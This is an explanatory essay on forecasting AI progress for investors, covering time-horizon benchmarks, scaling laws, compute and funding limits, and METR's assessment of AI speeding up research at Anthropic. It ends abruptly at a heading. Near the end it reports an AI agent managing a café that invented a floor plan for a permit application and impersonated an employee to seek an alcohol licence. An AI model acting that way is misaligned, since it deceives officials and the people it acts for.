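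*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out a weakness in the new method. Under the formula above, a model could score exactly 100% only if its capability were infinite, so a perfect score must be replaced with a slightly lower one, and the number chosen affects the capability estimate. With an s of 0.1, a score of 99% puts a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% puts it 69 points above. Scores on other benchmarks will pull the estimate back, but the problem will get worse as models achieve more perfect scores.

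Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 was above Epoch's trend line for reasoning models released before Astra. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their trend was already steeper than the one before them, so the index, like METR's chart, shows that progress has sped up. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is one data point.

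The agreement is also weaker than it looks, because the two measures test similar skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted those subjects, where a computer can check answers during training. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML V2 results for comparison.

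Points on the index may not stand for equal amounts of capability. Each degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. A small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. This objection applies to both the index and time horizons. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by five points, and nobody can say whether that is a bigger improvement than the previous five. Time horizons at least have a unit that people understand, but Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps in capability either.

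The length of the tasks that language models can complete has grown exponentially, but their capability in some deeper sense may have grown faster or slower. Claims of exponential progress are therefore less precise than they sound. An investor doesn't need that deeper measure if there is some way to connect longer tasks with work that customers will pay for.

### Tasks that a computer can't mark

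Much valuable work, such as deciding which research project to pursue, has no answer that a program can check. The November METR report therefore includes some tasks that people must judge. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

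Models have nonetheless made progress. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are improving at work that is hard to score. But there are only a few such tasks, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a change in verbal grades. The results show that models are behind people on these tasks, but they don't show that judgment has stalled. How fast models are catching up is almost unknown.

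METR's evaluations of individual models show the same contrast. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including conceptual arguments and a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set target as fast as possible. Strong performance on the speedrun was a main reason METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, a judgment METR limited to verifiable tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text of that evaluation before METR signed it off.

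### When models outgrow the tests

Even on checkable tasks, the best models have become difficult to measure. METR estimates a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and needs plenty of shorter and longer tasks to do this well. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, one or two results can change the estimate a lot. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. In June, it could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's horizon using 38 of its hardest software tasks.

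The remedy is to write longer tasks and have people do them, which gets more expensive as the models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. If two people were timed on every task, METR would need at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. A million dollars is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but few specialists can spare most of a week for a test, and a new model may be out by the time they finish.

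To save resources, METR has estimated some of the times people need to complete tasks instead of measuring them. In the January 2026 set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer. Faisal notes that human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. The chart therefore has the least direct evidence for tasks that take a day or more, which are the most commercially interesting. Benchmark scores can also stop rising while models continue to improve, because there are no more points to gain.

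### From passing a test to doing paid work

METR says that a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean a model can do a professional's full day of work. The people whose times METR uses have never seen the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced staff. A programmer who knows the code might finish one of METR's two-hour tasks in much less time. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program scoring it.

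For example, a change to computer code can pass every automatic test and still be hard to read or break the project's conventions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short article from April, reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. A company that paid for those changes would still have needed someone to review them all. Newer models may do better.

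OpenAI has now published figures on work that its own researchers gave to coding agents, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The tasks weren't written as tests, which makes this some of the best evidence so far on whether the trend extends to real jobs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

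| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's agents improved a lot in seven months, but their success rate is still well below what METR's chart might lead people to expect. A model with a 27-hour horizon and a success curve shaped like GPT-5's would complete about 86% of three-hour tasks on METR's tests, while OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their jobs of that length. Drawing the same kind of curve through the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for OpenAI's real work. The two October figures give a little over two hours. By this rough estimate, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than on METR's tasks. The true improvement may have been greater, because people tend to give harder jobs to agents they trust more.

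Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company selling agents for monitoring would therefore have a much more reliable product than one selling them for that kind of programming, even if both used the same model. Agents can also be expensive to run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users ran up compute bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

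The investor and author Ramez Naam makes the most forceful use of these figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that estimates in the style of METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as that at Google. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart, so the gap has been widening.

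The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Naam compared the companies' results with horizons estimated from the models' scores on Epoch's index, not with horizons METR had measured for the same models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam responds to in the article. If one real job in ten is impossible as described, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, that alone would cut the 80% horizon by more than half, but it would leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

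The value of a given success rate depends on how long it takes to check the work. For example, an agent might get a job right half the time when the job takes an employee three hours. If the employee can check the result in 15 minutes and redoes the failures from scratch, the job takes an average of 1 hour 45 minutes of human time, a saving of over 40%. If checking takes two hours, the average is 3 hours 30 minutes, and the company would do better without the agent. METR's tasks all have quick automatic checks. The trend on them is therefore good evidence about ability in work such as fixing a program that already has thorough tests, but much weaker evidence about legal advice or corporate strategy, where finding the mistake may take as long as doing the work.

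The trend may still tell investors something about those other fields. METR has found similar exponential growth in several domains, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the tests, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at the latest rate and three years at the old one. If it improves more slowly, as Naam's figures suggest, the delay grows every year. For a developer with bills due in 2030, which case holds could matter more than whether METR's doubling time is three months or five.

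## Why progress might continue, speed up or slow

How long the measured trends last depends on what drives them. Developers improve models by using more compute for training, gathering more or better data, finding better algorithms, rewarding models for completing tasks, and letting finished models work longer on each answer. Each method has its own limits, so progress can continue for a while after one stops helping. But nearly all of them cost money, and much of that money comes from investors who expect progress to continue.

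### What ten times more compute buys

Researchers call the first stage of training, on ordinary text, pretraining, and they call the model's average error in predicting the next token the loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, a team at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. A formula of this kind is a scaling law:

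L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text, because no model can predict every next word.

Hoffmann and colleagues got some of the numbers wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published uncertainty ranges were so narrow that the team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them, and it had probably done fewer than 500. The program searching for the best fit had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. The corrected formula is

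L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The faulty fit implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original method in several ways and confirmed its recommended balance between model size and training data.

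The table starts from Chinchilla and applies the corrected formula. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so for ten times more compute, both rise by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The avoidable loss is the part of the loss above E.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
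| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times more | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, whatever the starting point. The first increase lowers the total loss by less than 3% for ten times the cost, and each later one lowers it by less. Loss is logarithmic, though, so small differences per token compound over a long text. After the first increase, the model would assign a correct 100-token continuation almost 200 times the probability it did before.

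The lower rows of the table are much less certain than the upper ones. Hoffmann and colleagues' models mostly had fewer than 16 billion parameters, and the estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03. In the last row the total avoidable loss is only 0.046, so nobody can tell from this formula how much room for improvement would be left.

Even a perfect forecast of loss wouldn't show what the next model could do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens are routine. If a model learned to multiply long numbers, its predictions would improve on so few tokens that the average would hardly move. Many useful jobs also require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 50-step job about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. Steady improvement in accuracy per step would look to a customer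 like a sudden new ability. Developers can therefore plan a training run to reach a target loss without knowing whether they will have a better product to sell.

### Data, algorithms and longer answers

Under Hoffmann's rule, both data and compute constrain progress. Training a model with a thousand times more compute than Chinchilla used would take about 32 times more text, and people don't write good text nearly fast enough to keep up. Developers can repeat text, have models write new text, or add other material such as video, but none of these is certain to be as useful as new human writing.

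Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success on tasks, avoids part of the problem because a model can learn from thousands of attempts at one good task. But someone still has to build the tasks, and answers are easiest to mark reliably in subjects like programming and mathematics, where measured progress has been fastest.

Better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that algorithmic progress is worth about 3.5 times more compute each year. Prices have fallen faster. Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers found the cost of a fixed level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, so the 13-fold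 fall isn't due to better algorithms alone.

A developer can also improve results without changing the model, by spending more compute on each answer so that the model can reason for longer or try several times. If the model solves a problem on 20% of attempts and a program can recognise a right answer, ten attempts will produce at least one right answer 89% of the time. But every task handled this way takes ten times the compute.

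### How fast the inputs are growing

The chips sold each quarter have about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold a year earlier, a doubling every nine months. In 2023 the increase was about sixfold. Bogaart and colleagues mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull between chip generations.

Epoch's Jason Li estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once if they all used frontier models. Working around the clock, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the chips could run almost two billion agents. Stewart says the open question is whether there will be demand for so many agents. Without enough demand, the chips will be available for research and training, but customers won't be paying for them.

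The supply of chips is unlikely to grow fast enough to sustain the current growth in the largest training runs. The cost of training a frontier model has been rising about fivefold a year, according to the Epoch estimate that Raffel cites. If spending on the largest run rises fivefold a year while new computing capacity rises 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity at least doubles every year. A run that used 5% of new capacity would use at least 80% four years later. Long before then, developers would have to slow the growth of their runs, share a run, or outbid everyone who wanted the chips to serve customers.

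Electricity could also limit progress. Assuming chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, each year's new chips would need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. After five years, new chips would need 18 times as much. Power stations and grid connections often take longer to build than the data centres that need them.

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what slower growth in compute would do to time horizons. In their model, a horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and good ideas get harder to find. A shortage of compute therefore slows progress twice. Since horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

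growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

The constant is c, and both rates are logarithmic. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. The study tested one part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute roughly as expected, although the gains levelled off a little for the largest models.

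The study then used OpenAI's spending plans, which implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. It projected that models would reach a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) in 2033, whereas the old trend pointed to 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Those dates now look much too late. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, models would reach one month in autumn 2027. If the rule holds and the growth rate of compute halves, they would get there in mid-2028.

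Recent history fits the rule poorly. Horizons grew faster after 2024, even though the supply of new chips was growing more slowly than in 2023. This suggests that something besides total compute sped up progress. It doesn't refute the rule, because individual developers may have bought a larger share of those chips or moved more of them to research.

### Was the faster pace a one-off?

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate to explain the steep trend since 2024. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning compute by ten raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of only 9%. Another tenfold increase takes the total to 200, and a third takes it to 1,100, more than five times as much. So after a few years, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the whole compute budget. On this argument,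 the trend was steep because developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of their compute. Some forecasters therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, with horizons again doubling about every seven months.

The predicted slowdown has not happened in 2026, though it could still come in 2027. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues were still measuring a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for earlier reasoning models on Epoch's index. The gains from reinforcement learning may also have begun to fade while something else, such as AI help with research, has made up the difference.

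The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the leading edge of the industry hasn't sped up twice. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

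If this explanation is right, the recent speed is weaker evidence that AI is now improving itself. The explanation is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown soon. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after it steepened, but it should have started flattening if the gain were running out.

A similar dispute concerns pretraining at OpenAI. On 24 November 2026 METR published an analysis of company data that showed the loss falling faster than before. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it fixed the problem, could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing capacity within a few months. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. If the explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up.

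### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's private estimate was just below two. METR examined the question from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of models.

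METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and the dates when most employees gained access to them. This information matters because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse requests for information.

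Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimates behind that judgment, which applies only to well-specified tasks:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team) |
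| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A pace of two means that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. The 95% range is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well, and that some of them showed almost no acceleration. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which may make the later speedup look larger than it was. The lower figure for all developers is consistent with this, though METR suggests the gap could instead arise because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. However, the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look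 more likely than a single jump.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If the company's pace has doubled, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas.

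In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That estimate doesn't measure how much faster the company progresses, because a faster programmer may still wait days for a training run to finish. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had made this criticism of an earlier Anthropic survey, adding that its sample was small and its questions too coarse.

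Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a cut mattered. It also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

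Two circumstances make the result more credible than a finding from such a heavily cut document would normally be. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) Anthropic also had little reason to want a high figure, at least for regulatory purposes, because its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold, which its share prospectus said it "may imminently meet". However, a company about to sell shares might not mind a reputation for rapid progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

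Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their compute. If several companies did so, their figures would do more to establish the cause of the acceleration than another index of test scores would.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

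If the pace of progress doubled once, later models would arrive some years sooner, but if it kept doubling, almost any long-range forecast of an AI company would be useless. The argument for continued doubling is that better models do more research, which produces still better models.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that the effect on research labour must already be very large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of growth a year. For the total to double from two to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

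Finding better algorithms takes compute as well as labour, because researchers need to test their ideas. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times for a twofold to threefold speedup. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but both numbers are too uncertain for the agreement to mean much.

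Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on a race between AI labour and the difficulty of new ideas. An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' study adds labour to their model, and in slightly different notation the formula is

growth rate of Q ∝ (R^s × X^(1−s))^m ÷ Q^d

Q is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is research labour and X is compute for experiments. The exponent s is the weight of labour, m measures how much extra effort helps, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research and its labour rises in proportion to Q^k, then with compute fixed, the growth rate of Q is proportional to Q^(ksm − d). Progress therefore speeds up if ksm is larger than d and slows down if it is smaller. If s is one half and both m and d are 1, k has to be greater than 2 for progress to speed up, so doubling efficiency would have to more than quadruple the useful labour.

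Nobody has measured these exponents well. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes recent evidence as a sign that k is high, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour. Davidson is less sure about compute. Progress doubled without faster growth in compute, so economists who thought a fixed supply of compute would stop extra labour from helping at all seem to have been wrong. But a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may only work, or only show a benefit, at a scale nobody can yet afford. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way".

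Part of this reasoning rests on the claim that compute did not accelerate, which is disputable. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but researchers also use compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. To double the pace, a company could multiply labour alone by 3.5 or double both labour and compute. If it doubles both, much of the gain comes from the extra compute, and Tadepalli's estimate of AI's own share falls below 50%.

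This is an inference from incentives, and the figures that would confirm it are not public. Arguably, AI also deserves credit for the extra compute if its help made the compute worth buying. But the distinction between AI's labour and extra compute still matters to investors, because progress that needs more compute at every step also needs more money at every step. If progress does depend on extra compute in this way, the evidence that labour alone doubled the pace is much weaker than Davidson supposes.

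OpenAI's figures also suggest that a shortage of compute may be limiting AI research. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that the company's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens in coding tools as in July, and that code per contributor had also risen steeply, but that the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. However, each experiment may have become larger or better chosen. Other evidence suggests that full automation of AI research is some way off. Epoch tested in autumn 2026 whether frontier models could do it, and Stewart summed up the answer as "not yet". Naam finds that models have much shorter time horizons on real research work than on benchmarks.

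METR reported that it could foresee no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis, so the most important part of the case for continuing feedback is the hardest for outsiders to examine. There is good evidence that AI now helps substantially with AI research, but much weaker evidence that each round of help will be larger than the one before. Developers or governments could also deliberately slow progress, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged the industry to do.

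### How share prices can change the progress they depend on

AI systems that do research also need compute, so even with a strong feedback loop, a developer would still have to raise money. Some of that money comes from customers, and *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a "flywheel" in which revenue pays for more compute. By its count, revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter works out at about 4.4-fold a year, which is still very fast but well below its previous tenfold rate.

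Investors supply much of the rest, and the higher a company's valuation, the smaller the stake it must give up to raise a given sum. To raise $50 billion, a company worth $1 trillion must sell new shares amounting to just under 5% of the enlarged company, while one worth $200 billion must sell 20%. A high share price also helps a developer borrow and keep researchers who take part of their pay in shares. High valuations therefore help developers pay for the compute that supports progress, and progress in turn supports the valuations.

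A fall in a developer's share price can also slow its progress, which can lower the price further. Suppose a developer plans to triple its research compute next year and to cover 60% of the budget by selling shares. The share price then halves because interest rates rise, with no bad news about AI. If the company sells only as many shares as it had planned, its budget shrinks by 30% and its compute grows 2.1-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, a horizon that would have doubled every 3.6 months now doubles every 5.3 months, so over the year it grows less than fivefold instead of tenfold. Investors who had priced the shares for the faster path would then have reason to mark them down again, this time because of slower technical progress.

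How much a funding shortage would slow progress depends on which companies were short of money. Google and Microsoft can pay for data centres out of profits from older businesses, though their shareholders can still press them to spend less. If only one developer's shares fell, its rivals could hire its staff and rent the computers it gave up, and progress at the frontier might hardly slow. A fall across the whole industry would be more serious, because many of the companies that buy compute, sell it and invest in one another would be cutting back together. Even then, chips would be cheaper, so a smaller budget would buy more than expected, and developers would still have their algorithms and finished models.

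A fall in funding would also take time to slow progress. Data centres that were nearly complete would probably still open, and models already in training would still come out, so capability could keep rising for a year or more after funding began to fall. Investors who relied on measured trends during that period would see no sign that the inputs behind them were already growing more slowly.

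## How past forecasts did and how to weigh present ones

Few investors can judge whether chips, algorithms and money will keep improving models, so most rely on other people's forecasts. Recently, most of those forecasts have been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

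| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
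| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Todd made the FrontierMath forecast after joining LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in August 2025. Todd allowed up to 16 months for models to reach 32%, and they passed it in four months or less. By September 2026 the forecast was 62 points too low, which makes the mistake look worse than it was. Test scores tend to rise slowly at first and then very quickly through the middle of the range, so predicting a score a year too late can mean missing by most of the scale. Todd admits to not having fully appreciated this, and points out that a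 rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The revenue forecasts missed by less, but even a scenario known for predicting fast progress set revenue too low. *AI 2027*, published by a group of forecasters in 2025, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. Events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so a forecaster can overestimate how fast the technology will advance and still underestimate sales.

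Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. An investor might judge those leaders more harshly than Todd does, because a year's delay that a customer may not mind might put a developer with fixed bills out of business.

### Whether the questions favoured the answer

Most of Todd's questions concern mathematics, programming and revenue. Measured progress has been fastest in the first two, so forecasts about them were the most likely to be too low.

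A different choice of questions gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most publicized predictions about AI. Five of the 12 had been graded by August 2026, and only the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were too optimistic. Geoffrey Hinton thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman said agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code that year.

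Predictions often get attention because they are extreme, so a list of well-known ones will contain many that were too high. Marking each one as a hit or a miss also hides the size of the error, since Amodei's and Hinton's predictions each count as one miss. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by mid-2026 Anthropic was saying Claude wrote 80% of the company's own code. Amodei's prediction was therefore late in coming true, but not absurd for a leading AI company. Hinton's is five years overdue.

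The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* falls between these extremes. It counted two of its ten predictions for the past year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) objects that the report's latest set ends with "AGI 2027" without defining the term. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, but forecasters set very different thresholds for it, so nobody can fairly mark the prediction right or wrong without a definition.

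Todd has good evidence that people underestimated AI's measured capability and revenue, but not that they underestimate AI in general. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd counts them as right.

### The plateau that GPT-5 seemed to show

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 persuaded many people that progress was stalling. Two weeks later, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, by the writer Cal Newport, suggested that AI might not get much better for a while. Newport argued that larger pretraining runs had stopped bringing large gains some time after GPT-4. Developers had turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of work. Newport compared this to souping up a car instead of building a more powerful one, and expected better products but no more large leaps.

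In 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". That November, he argued in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (Marcus, 2025) that models would keep making things up and reasoning unreliably because those faults were inherent to the technology. He wrote that scaling had largely stopped producing improvements, so a fall in demand was "sure to follow". He also argued that models were so easy to copy that they had become a commodity, which would earn little profit for anyone but Nvidia.

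GPT-5 was on the existing trend, as Wiblin notes. People were disappointed because they compared it with what they had hoped a model called GPT-5 would be. Zvi Mowshowitz warned at the time, in *GPT-5*, that the botched launch could give governments and companies the false impression that progress had stalled.

The impression lasted about four months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and by the end of the year Karpathy was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin finds no breakthrough that explains the change. Each step in a long task had become a little more reliable, until giving an agent a well-specified job was quicker than doing it yourself.

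Newport was partly right about the mechanism. The gains since 2024 have been largest in programming and mathematics, where post-training works best. But Newport wrongly assumed that narrow gains would be small. Programming is a huge market, and progress there has changed the way many programmers work.

Marcus's forecast of falling demand was badly wrong. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, rose by half even though much better chips were available. Anthropic's revenue run rate reached $47 billion in May. But Marcus was right that models would keep making mistakes. In 2026 the company Andon Labs let an AI agent manage a café in Stockholm. The agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. In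 two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Marcus didn't expect customers to find plenty of work for models that make mistakes, but evidently they have.

### Two careful forecasts

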